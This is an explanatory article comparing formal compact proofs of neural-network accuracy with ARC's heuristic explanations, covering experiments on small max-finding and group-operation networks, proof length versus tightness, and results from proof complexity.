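# Do heuristic explanations of neural networks avoid the length blowup of proofs?

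## Proofs, heuristic explanations and the costs to compare

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and after that, they alone determine the network's output for each input. The network's performance is the average score of its outputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this average is the network's accuracy.

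In practice, people estimate that average by testing the network on a sample. A sample reveals little about rare inputs that nobody tried, so some AI safety researchers have looked for ways to reason about all the inputs at once, starting from the weights. One way is to prove a theorem that covers every input, but the proof tends to be either enormous or weak. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposes using a heuristic explanation instead, which gives a reasoned best guess rather than certainty. This may take fewer resources than a proof, or it may only move the resource use somewhere less visible. To find out, we first have to decide which resources to count.

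### Proving that a network performs well

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study of small networks that pick the largest of a few numbers, set out the kind of theorem at issue. Write M for the network, t for an input, l for its correct label and f for the scoring rule. The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E is the average over all inputs and b is a number that the true average provably does not fall below.

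A proof of this kind has two parts: a computation, C, which takes in weights and returns a number, and an ordinary mathematical argument, Q, which proves that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true average performance. Running C on a particular network gives a bound, b. The whole proof consists of Q and a step-by-step record of that run. Q is tiny compared with the weights of any sizable network, so Gross and colleagues ignore it and measure the proof's length by the length of the record, which is the number of computing steps needed to check the proof. Tightness is b divided by the network's true average performance, so a tightness of 1 means that the two are equal.

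*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) treats the computation as a verifier, a program that receives the weights and a written interpretation, π, of how the network works. The verifier's output must not exceed the true accuracy, for any weights and any π, so a mistaken interpretation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. Without this requirement, a verifier could certify a false bound by accepting an unsupported claim in π that the accuracy is 100%.

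Two proofs of a network's accuracy require no interpretation of the network. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives a tightness of 1 at the greatest length. The empty proof observes that any network's accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computing. Jason Gross, lead author of *Compact Proofs*, told Filan (2025) in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that proofs can also fall anywhere between these two. For example, checking only half of the inputs, chosen from those the network gets right, proves an accuracy of at least 50%. These intermediate proofs don't require knowing how the network works either. A compact proof has to improve on their trade-off between length and tightness, giving a useful bound at a small fraction of the brute-force length.

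The length of a brute-force proof grows quickly with the length of the input. If an input is a sequence of four tokens (the units a network reads, here whole numbers) from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross put the time to run a small network on all of them at a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional token multiplies the number of inputs by 64. At the faster speed, checking all 1.07 billion five-token sequences takes about an hour, and checking all six-token sequences takes nearly three days. For eight tokens, which is still a very short sentence, the check takes 32 years.

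So a proof about a larger network has to take shortcuts, which replace the network with a simpler description and leave a remainder. ARC's concern is that the proof must then allow for the worst way the leftover parts could interact, even if those interactions have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. The same post compares the problem to one in pure mathematics, where a lack of pattern can be very hard to prove even when it is easy to believe in. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of pi are zeros, although there is no known reason for any other proportion.

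### Guessing until someone points out a relation

ARC proposes instead to assume the lack of pattern at the outset. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives a rule for estimating the average of a product XY. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we multiply the average of X by the average of Y, and we revise the estimate if somebody later notices a relation.

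Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Among the whole numbers up to a large N, roughly one in ln N is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were unrelated events, multiplying their probabilities would give about N/(ln N)² pairs in which both are prime. But the events are related, so this estimate needs correcting. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and the other odd primes lowers the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise it by about 30%, and the result agrees with actual counts. The same first step applied to x and x + 1 also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs, and therefore infinitely many as N grows, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

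Christiano and colleagues use this failure to distinguish two kinds of error. An estimate can be wrong by chance, as with a run of coin flips, and a probability attached to the estimate can express that. It can also be wrong because a relation went unnoticed, which no attached probability covers, as in the argument about x and x + 1, where the false conclusion had a probability of 1.

A program that reasons in this way is a heuristic estimator, written G(Y|π). Y is any precisely defined quantity, such as a network's accuracy, and π is the advice, meaning one or more arguments that point out structure relevant to Y. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the intended behavior by taking Y to be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no advice, G estimates each of the twenty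 digits as 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, and returns 90. Advice showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and adding that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once the advice covers all twenty digits, G returns the exact sum, 78. A proof checker, by contrast, provides no information about Y until it receives a complete proof.

G should also respect proofs. If π contains a proof that Y lies between two numbers, G's estimate must lie between them too. Heuristic explanations are thus meant to extend proofs, keeping whatever a proof establishes and filling in the rest with guesses. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a general-purpose estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that had them all. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a thesis written largely at ARC, treats a universal G as an aspiration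 and works with narrower estimators built for particular kinds of network.

### A circuit with a shared input

A very small case shows the difference between proving, guessing and sampling. Take three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each equal to 0 or 1 with even odds, and feed them into the circuit

(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3).

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. How often does the whole circuit output 1?

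Each inner gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. From that fact alone, one can prove only that the probability that both output 1 is between 0 and 1/4, because the gates might never output 1 together or might always do so. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is wrong because x2 feeds both gates. If the advice π includes this fact, the estimate can be corrected. Whenever the first gate outputs 1, x2 must be 1, so the second gate depends only on x3, which is 1 half the time. The corrected estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact because only one of the eight possible inputs (all three equal to 1) produces a 1.

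The first guess was too low here, but it can as easily be too high. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give the example of a circuit whose last gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Multiplying probabilities gives 30/64 as the probability of a 1, but the true value is 16/64, again because two gates share an input. In a circuit with millions of gates, π would list the shared inputs and other relations that matter, and G would multiply probabilities everywhere else.

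### Sampling, and estimates that do without it

Random sampling can answer the same question without analyzing the gates or accounting for x2. It draws the three inputs at random a few hundred times, runs the circuit on each draw, and reports the fraction of 1s, which will be close to 1/8. Sampling's error depends only on the number of draws and how much the output varies, regardless of how complicated the network is inside. This makes sampling a strong competitor to any method that must first understand the network's internals.

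Sampling is poor at estimating the probability of rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is one in 10^18, and sampling would need about 10^18 draws to estimate it. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million draws in total, and multiply the results.

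ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the network and not from the assumption that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but a later overview of its research gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior, either in the network as a whole or in any component inside it. One may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as one draws no conclusions about the others. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper on plain layered networks with random weights, gives a method that uses no sampled inputs. The method starts from a description of the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms it.

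The rule has a consequence that looks perverse at first. Wu considers a circuit that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose that somebody has run it on 100 different inputs and seen a 1 every time. Sampling puts the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other advice still counts every unexamined input as a coin flip, and returns

G = (½ × (2^n − 100) + 100) / 2^n.

For n = 20 that is about 0.50005. If the circuit really does always output 1, sampling gave the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is off by about half. ARC answers that in such a case the constant output has a short explanation, and that G would return 1 if given this explanation as advice. That may be right, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends entirely on advice that somebody has to supply.

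### Four things that "length" can mean

When one author calls an explanation short and another calls a proof long, they may be measuring different quantities. Four are worth keeping apart.

The simplest measure to compare is the explanation's size, the number of symbols needed to write π down. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human. The matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that such an explanation always suffices to equal sampling, rules out only explanations larger than the weights.

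We should also compare the time needed to compute with an explanation. For a proof, this is nearly the same as comparing size, because most of the proof is a record of the computation. But for a heuristic estimator, a short explanation π can require a long calculation. Sampling is the natural baseline. It needs about 10,000 runs of the network to reduce the typical error to a hundredth of the standard deviation of the network's outputs, so a mechanistic estimate of the same accuracy saves time only if it takes less time than those runs.

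Papers on compact proofs deliberately leave out the time it takes to find the explanation. Gross told Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, and that this does not count the hours researchers spend studying the network or the work of finding a complicated string that the proof contains. This convention is sensible for judging how good an explanation is, since a theorem that took years to prove is still proved. But it leaves out the work that now limits the method. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which tries to get proofs out of an auxiliary network trained on the main network's internal activity, identifies the difficulty of writing the proof, which people had so far done by hand, as the key bottleneck for larger models. Heuristic estimators also leave out the search. G uses the arguments it receives and does not look for its own, and Wu warns that good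 ones may be computationally hard to find. A comparison between proofs and heuristic explanations is useful only if it counts the search for both or for neither.

The last cost is missed structure, which includes both the risk that a relation nobody pointed out has spoiled the estimate and the effort of making that risk small. A valid proof has no such risk because it accounts for every possible interaction, at the expense of a longer proof or a looser bound. Wu notes that G can have no comparable guarantee, and that selectively chosen arguments may be able to lead it to almost any wrong answer. ARC hopes to gain confidence by searching for structure thoroughly enough, which reduces part of the risk but adds search time. Even without such selection, a correct argument can make the estimate less accurate along the way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown quantities,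 each either +1 or −1, whose sum G first estimates as 0. A correct proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved further from it.

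## Experiments with proofs: what a shorter proof costs

Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between length and tightness on a task small enough for the brute-force proof to finish. They trained 151 small networks, which differed only in their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then ran 102 proof strategies on every network. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, so a proved bound and its tightness are almost the same number. They chose a simple task to find out whether it was possible at all to reason formally about a network with less computation than brute force.

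### How the network finds the largest number

The networks are transformers, which move information between the tokens of a sequence through a step called attention. In this step, the last position gives every token a score, which sets how much of that token's information the last position takes in. Each network has one attention step, no other layers, and a direct path from the last token to the output.

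The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token that the last position might attend to. Gross and colleagues found that the rows are nearly identical and that the scores rise steadily from left to right, so the network attends more to larger tokens, whatever the last token is. Increasing a token's value by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so a token that is larger by 3 gets about 40 times as much.

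The network then copies what it attends to. For example, attending to a 50 raises the output score for 50 more than the score for any other number. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The remaining parts of the network, including everything that depends on the order of the tokens, have small entries and little effect. Setting the order-dependent attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

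The rows of the score table are so alike that the table is close to having rank one. A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of a single row, so a 64-by-64 matrix of rank one can be rebuilt from 64 + 64 numbers instead of 4,096. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values give the sizes of the pieces. In these networks, the largest singular value of the score table is about 7,800 and the next is about 13.

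### Removing cases from the proof

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation. They set the parts that the explanation leaves out to zero or average values and check whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would hurt performance most. If the answer is still right, it is right no matter what those parts do. To save work, a proof must also group inputs and check only the worst case in each group.

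The "cubic" proof, named because its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, groups sequences by their largest token and their last token. Suppose the largest is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 10 and 30. The attention step takes a weighted average, so mixing 10 and 30 can't do more harm than using the worse of the two in both positions. If the network passes the check with two 10s and with two 30s, it must also be right with one of each. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens, assuming the worst about their order. This leaves roughly 180,000 cases instead of 16.8 million.

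An even shorter proof can consider only two tokens at a time, rather than every combination of three, and must assume the worst about the third. This does little harm when the third token is well below the largest. The network gives much more weight to larger tokens, so the third has little influence, whichever token it is. The "sub-cubic" proofs therefore use a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treat every token at least that far below the largest as if it were the worst of them. They count a sequence as wrong if it has a token inside the gap, which applies to about 6.9% of all sequences.

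The proof's length includes storing and verifying the gaps, but not finding them. Gross and colleagues note that the simplest way to find the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but they expect it would be easy to find them faster.

Considering two tokens at a time also loses information when quantities offset each other. Suppose the proof requires the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing f and g separately takes little computation, but it allows y to have one value in f and another in g. If f is about 10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2, while g is about −10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2, the true sum is always near 0, but the separate minimums add up to about −10.

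The paper's "mean+diff trick" fixes most of this. For each y, it averages f over x, adds that average to g, and minimizes the result. It then separately minimizes f's variation around the average. In the example, both minimums are near 0, and so is the bound. The trick helps whenever f depends mostly on y rather than x. Without it, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349, with about the same number of operations.

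The remaining strategies are meant to avoid computing the full score table. The network stores the table as a product of smaller matrices, and multiplying them out takes a number of steps proportional to the network's width times the square of the vocabulary size. A "low-rank" or "quadratic" proof computes the dominant rank-one part exactly and bounds the rest with a method that takes little compute. The paper also tries this approach on the direct path.

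| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank scores and direct path | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Quadratic scores | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic scores and direct path | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

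(The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. Operations and unexplained dimensions, a measure discussed below, are rounded to the nearest power of 2.)

Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Going from cubic to sub-cubic cuts the work by a factor of 16 and lowers accuracy by 25 points. Going from sub-cubic to fully quadratic lowers it by another 42 points and, with a vocabulary of 64, cuts almost no work. It would cut more in a network with a larger vocabulary, but only on the parts of the proof it shortens. The paper gives no comparable shortcut for the copying part, so the work for the whole proof still grows with the square of the vocabulary size times the width.

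Shorter proofs have a much larger advantage over brute force on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 networks, some of which pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, far more than any computer could perform, so they estimated the true accuracy by sampling, at about 99.5%. The cubic proof finishes in under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average, while the sub-cubic bound drops to 56.1%. Because the true accuracy is an estimate, the tightness of these guaranteed bounds is uncertain.

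### Does a shorter proof need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. To test this, they measured how much a proof leaves unexplained. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, counts the free numbers that would still have to be determined by observation if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were correct. The brute-force proof assumes nothing about that structure and treats the network as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 output scores to each of 64^4 sequences, which leaves 64^5, or 2^30, free numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14.

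Across the strategies, proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained also tend to be shorter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities are linked by construction. A proof has to work through its unexplained parts by enumeration, which makes it longer. Most of the correlation's range also comes from the gap between brute force and the other strategies. Among the compact proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions varies only from about 2^12 to 2^14. The network has 8,320 weights, or about 2^13, so by this measure even the shortest proofs leave nearly as many dimensions unexplained as the network has weights.

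Comparing networks at a fixed proof length avoids the circularity. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the score table as if it had rank one, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. The measure of closeness is the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages 620. The same proof gave tighter bounds for networks with a higher ratio. In the strategy with the clearest trend, differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation in tightness. For networks trained on longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, the figure is between 22% and 42%. So a more accurate description gives a better bound, but much of the variation has other causes.

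When all the strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. The paper identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Within a class of proofs, better understanding tightens the bound, but the classes that use the most understanding also compress the network the most, and compression loses information.

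Much of the understanding used in the proofs has the form "this quantity varies more along one axis than another", which is what the mean+diff trick needs. To shorten the treatment of the score table, it is enough to know that one rank-one piece dominates. A person would probably first mention that this piece rises steadily with the size of the token, but that fact is not needed at that step. Gross and colleagues therefore would not expect an automated search for compact proofs to discover it. They also report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

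*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of what makes a good explanation of a network, recommends compact proofs as a way of grading explanations for both accuracy and simplicity, and says that useful bounds generally require an explanation of the network's mechanism. The experiment on largest numbers supports this for one task and one very small architecture. None of the 102 proof strategies gave a short, tight proof without such an explanation, but this does not show that such a proof is impossible. For example, the researchers could not shorten the proof's treatment of the copying part and take this as a sign that they do not fully understand that part, but they might just have missed a proof technique.

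### How small leftovers add up

The sharp fall in the quadratic bounds comes largely from parts of the network that hardly matter in practice. The score table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest one or two rank-one pieces from each matrix and looked at the product of what was left. The four remainders look like noise, with entries close to normally distributed. A proof that uses the rank-one description still has to bound how much this leftover product could shift one token's score relative to another's in the same row.

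Multiplying out the remainders gives the exact answer for the network that the authors studied most closely, but avoiding that multiplication was the point of the exercise. They therefore tried cheaper bounds on the same quantity:

| Method | Largest possible difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out and double the largest entry | about 2 |
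| Multiply out in part, then bound the last product | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | about 43 |
| Bound every product in turn, multiplying out nothing | 97.06 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders | 2,732 |

The values 5.67 and 97.06 come from the same inequality. For a product of matrices A and B, the difference between two entries in row r is at most

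Σ_k |A_rk| · max_(i,j) (B_ki − B_kj).

The sum has one term for each column k of A. In the real product, positive and negative terms largely cancel. The inequality uses absolute values, so nothing cancels. It overstates the difference by a factor of 3 when used once, after some of the matrices have been combined, and by a factor of 52 when used at every stage. In return, the computation for this part of the proof grows only with the vocabulary size times the width, which is roughly the number of weights involved.

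The network's attention scores for neighboring tokens, such as 49 and 50, differ by about 7 in the same units as these errors. The true leftover of 1.85 is too small to change which token gets more attention, and so is the bound of 5.67. The bound of 97.06 is about 14 times the gap between neighbors, so a proof that uses it cannot rule out that a 37 gets more attention than a 50. With the direct path handled the same way, switching from the method that gives 5.67 to the one that gives 97.06 lowers the network's proved accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

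The four remainders turned out to have some structure. Replacing their entries with random draws of similar size gave a largest difference of 1.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for larger tokens, possibly because large maximums tend to be further from the runner-up in the training data, so noise there does less damage. Someone who assumed the remainders were random would have guessed about 30% too low without detecting the error, but that error is tiny compared with a bound that is 52 times too high.

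*Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), the slides for a talk by the group, lists noise first among the open problems in scaling up the method. The possible remedies listed are fine-tuning the network, heuristic arguments and sampling. Another open problem is how to suppress error that grows exponentially with the number of layers. This growth cannot appear in a one-layer network.

### Proofs about other small networks

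Networks that pick the largest number have no layers of ordinary neurons. Wu and colleagues later studied networks with one hidden layer of such neurons, which learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The ways of shuffling a deck of cards form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. They found that these networks are approximately equivariant, meaning that changing an input by a group element changes the result in a matching way. This symmetry is useful in a proof because a conclusion about one input carries over to others.

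Their compact proof confirmed the explanation for a large fraction, but not all, of the networks they trained. They also tried to build proofs from earlier explanations of the same kind of network but could not get a useful bound. According to the summary in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. This is stronger evidence for the link between proofs and understanding than the count of unexplained dimensions, because here the proofs distinguished between rival explanations that other people had proposed.

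The obstacle was different for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Earlier researchers had worked out what most parts of a small transformer do when it performs this task, but they treated its layer of neurons as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that one earlier account described the layer's behavior by running it on every input. That description is as large as the behavior it describes, so it cannot shorten a proof.

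Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, found a pattern in what had looked like a collection of unrelated neurons, which gave a shorter description of the layer and a shorter proof. In their account, the neurons together perform numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices. Each neuron supplies a slice, and a layer with infinitely many neurons would give the exact area. The real layer's error is then the error of approximating a smooth curve by a limited number of slices, which one can bound without running every input. Yip and colleagues used this to obtain a compact bound on the layer's error, aiming to keep the computation proportional to the number of weights. The noise in the score table had no such short description.

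Both tasks are still small. Each has two inputs, so the number of cases grows only with the square of the number of possible values, and brute force remains practical. A language model would have far too many possible inputs to check this way.

### Attempts on larger networks

Some proofs now cover networks that do more realistic work, but they do not bound the network's average accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies existing verification software to vision models. It extracts a circuit, a subset of the network's components, and proves that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a chosen region of inputs. This is a stronger guarantee than testing individual images, but it covers only a region around particular inputs.

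*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, also co-authored by Gross, is the most direct attempt to extend compact proofs to language models. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the main network's activity at many layers at once as a sum of a few features from a single shared list. A general recipe then turns the crosscoder into a proof about the main network, so the proof doesn't have to be written by hand.

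The proof works through the layers in order. Let ε_l be a bound on the difference between the network's real activity at layer l and the crosscoder's description of it. Then

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + τ_l.

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs, and τ_l is the new error at that layer. The proof multiplies an error at the start by every K_l that follows. If each of four layers could triple a difference, the proof would have to multiply the initial error by 81, even if the real network never magnified it that much.

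The new error τ_l depends on how independently the features act. The crosscoder paper approximates each neuron's response by that of its single strongest feature and counts the influence of the other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error.

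With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Similar trade-offs between concentration and accuracy appeared in other language models across three orders of magnitude in size. But these are measurements of how well the description works, not proved bounds on a whole model.

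The proved bound is vacuous for the whole of TinyStories-33M. The only informative bounds are within individual layers of neurons, and the corresponding error terms for attention and for layer normalization, which rescales the activity between steps, have not been worked out. The theorem would also cover less than the one about largest numbers, because it concerns the loss on a fixed dataset rather than on every possible input. The proof still has to process each data point, though this takes less computation than running the network on it.

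As of this 2026 work, compact proofs have not given a useful bound for large language models. The authors suggest clustering input tokens and finding other ways to divide up the error, and they expect a tighter bound to generally require a longer proof.

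## Theory: why unstructured noise makes proofs long

In the networks that pick the largest number, the bound on the leftover noise that took the least compute was 52 times the true value. A short calculation shows why we should expect such a gap whenever a proof adds up many small errors without using their signs.

### Adding up small errors

Suppose that a number inside a network is off by the sum of m errors, ε_1 to ε_m. Each has size e, and its sign is unknown. A proof that uses only the sizes must allow for the case in which all the signs agree, so the best it can establish is

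|ε_1 + … + ε_m| ≤ m·e.

To find the typical total, square the sum and take the average:

E[(ε_1 + … + ε_m)²] = Σ_i E[ε_i²] + Σ_(i≠j) E[ε_i·ε_j].

The squares of the m errors, each of size e, add up to m·e². If each error is positive as often as negative and no two are related, the product of any two different errors averages zero, so the square of the total averages m·e². The typical total, meaning the square root of that average, is then √m·e. The worst case, m·e, is √m times as large.

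For 1,024 errors of size 0.01, the worst-case total is 10.24, which occurs when all the signs agree. If the signs behave like coin flips, the typical total is 0.32, which is 32 times smaller. The probability that the total reaches even 1.6 is then below one in 100,000, and the probability that all the signs agree is one in 2^1023.

This calculation uses the presumption of independence only once, to set the products of 523,776 pairs of errors to zero. If every pair instead had a correlation of just 0.01, the average square would be 11.2 times as large and the typical total would be 1.07, more than three times the guess. That is still only about a tenth of the total the proof must allow for.

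The gap multiplies with each layer. Suppose a network has four layers of 1,024 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before, and every weight is +1/32 or −1/32, in no particular pattern. If each input is off by 0.01, the typical error stays at 0.01 in every layer, because √1024 × 1/32 = 1. But a proof that handles one layer at a time and uses only the sizes of the weights must multiply its bound by 1,024 × 1/32 = 32 at each layer. The bound grows from 0.01 to 0.32, 10.24, 328 and finally 10,486, about a million times the typical error.

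More computation gives a much better bound. A weight matrix can multiply the length of a list of errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) by at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is about 2 for matrices like these. The input errors have length 0.32, so after four layers their length is at most 0.32 × 2^4 = 5.12, and no single error can exceed that. This bound is about 500 times the typical error instead of a million times. But standard methods of certifying a largest singular value take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the layer's width, compared with the square for adding up absolute values.

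In this example one could also multiply the four matrices together and get the exact answer. Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that multiplying matrices doesn't take that much compute even in large networks, where the vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens. Proofs become long because of the nonlinear steps between the matrices, such as neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. A proof has to consider the different ways these steps might interact, which can take as much work as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

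### Proving that nothing is there

A proof that errors cancel has to rule out every pattern in their signs that would stop them from cancelling. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimate has to account only for the relations people have noticed so far.

ARC gives an example from a vision network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. The weights between them suggest that the earlier neuron activates the later one. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels this influence, whereas researchers who study such circuits normally assume that none does until somebody finds one. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to show that nothing in the body acts like a deadly poison, including poisons that can kill in tiny doses.

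Mathematics has many problems of this kind. Besides the digits of pi, ARC's 2024 post lists the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 3 leads to 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An argument from independence makes the conjecture plausible. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 gives an even number, and if that number is otherwise like a random even number, it can be halved twice on average before it becomes odd. One tripling and two halvings multiply the number by about 3/4, so it should shrink in the long run. But a proof must exclude every exception, and for natural generalizations of the problem, no algorithm can settle all cases.

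Another example comes from hash functions, which scramble data for use in cryptography. The hash function SHA-256 turns its input into 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. Christiano and colleagues treat the 2^256 outputs as independent and random, so each has a 2^−256 chance of being all zeros, and the probability that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Writing down such an input would prove that one exists, but if none exists, nobody knows a way to prove it that is much better than trying every input.

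Christiano and colleagues also went through a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they judged for themselves what counted as convincing.

These examples are evidence that proofs of patternlessness are hard to find, but not that they are long, since people might have missed a short one. Gross gave Filan an example that bears more directly on length. Two directions are at right angles if their dot product is zero. Among 10,000 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product is about 0.03, and the largest among all 50 million pairs is almost certainly below 0.2. The straightforward way to certify that bound for a particular list of directions is to calculate every dot product, which takes about 50 billion multiplications,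 although the list contains only 10 million numbers. Gross said that doing this faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. The same problem arises in a network when parts with different functions share a space and a proof has to bound how much they interfere.

### Formulas whose refutations must be long

Proof complexity is the study of how long the shortest proof of a statement must be. Many of its theorems concern 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of clauses, each with three variables or their negations, such as "x4 or not x17 or x62". An assignment makes every variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true part.

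Choose 600 clauses at random over 100 variables. A given assignment fails a clause only if all three parts are false, so it satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. There are 2^100 assignments, and the expected number that satisfy all 600 clauses is

2^100 · (7/8)^600 ≈ 2 × 10^−5.

So at most about one in 50,000 such formulas has a satisfying assignment. This one-line argument proves a theorem about random formulas in general, but for a particular formula it gives only a very good guess that no satisfying assignment exists, because somebody could have picked the clauses to fit a secret assignment.

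Resolution is a system for proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. It has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Deriving an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, refutes the formula. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas have no short resolution refutations. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) restates their theorem for formulas with n variables and k variables in each clause. The theorem applies when the number of clauses per variable, divided by 2^k, is at least 0.7, and in the example it is 6/8 = 0.75. Then, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the formula is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation has at least (1 + ε)^n steps, for some fixed ε above zero. The theorem describes growth and gives no useful figure for formulas with 100 variables, which modern solvers handle easily.

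*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) gives an argument of this kind. It assigns each clause in a refutation a count, which is the smallest number of original clauses that together imply it. The count is one for an original clause and large for the empty clause, because in a random formula any small set of clauses involves so many different variables that some assignment satisfies them all. A resolution step can at most add the counts of the two clauses it combines, so some clause in the refutation has a medium count. A medium-sized set of original clauses has many variables that appear only once in it, and these have to remain in the derived clause. Every refutation therefore contains a very long clause. If a refutation were short, fixing a few variables at random would eliminate all its long clauses and leave a refutation of a similar formula with no long clauses, which is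 a contradiction.

The refutation is thus long because the formula lacks a pattern. If a few clauses happened to use the same few variables and contradict one another, they would give a short refutation.

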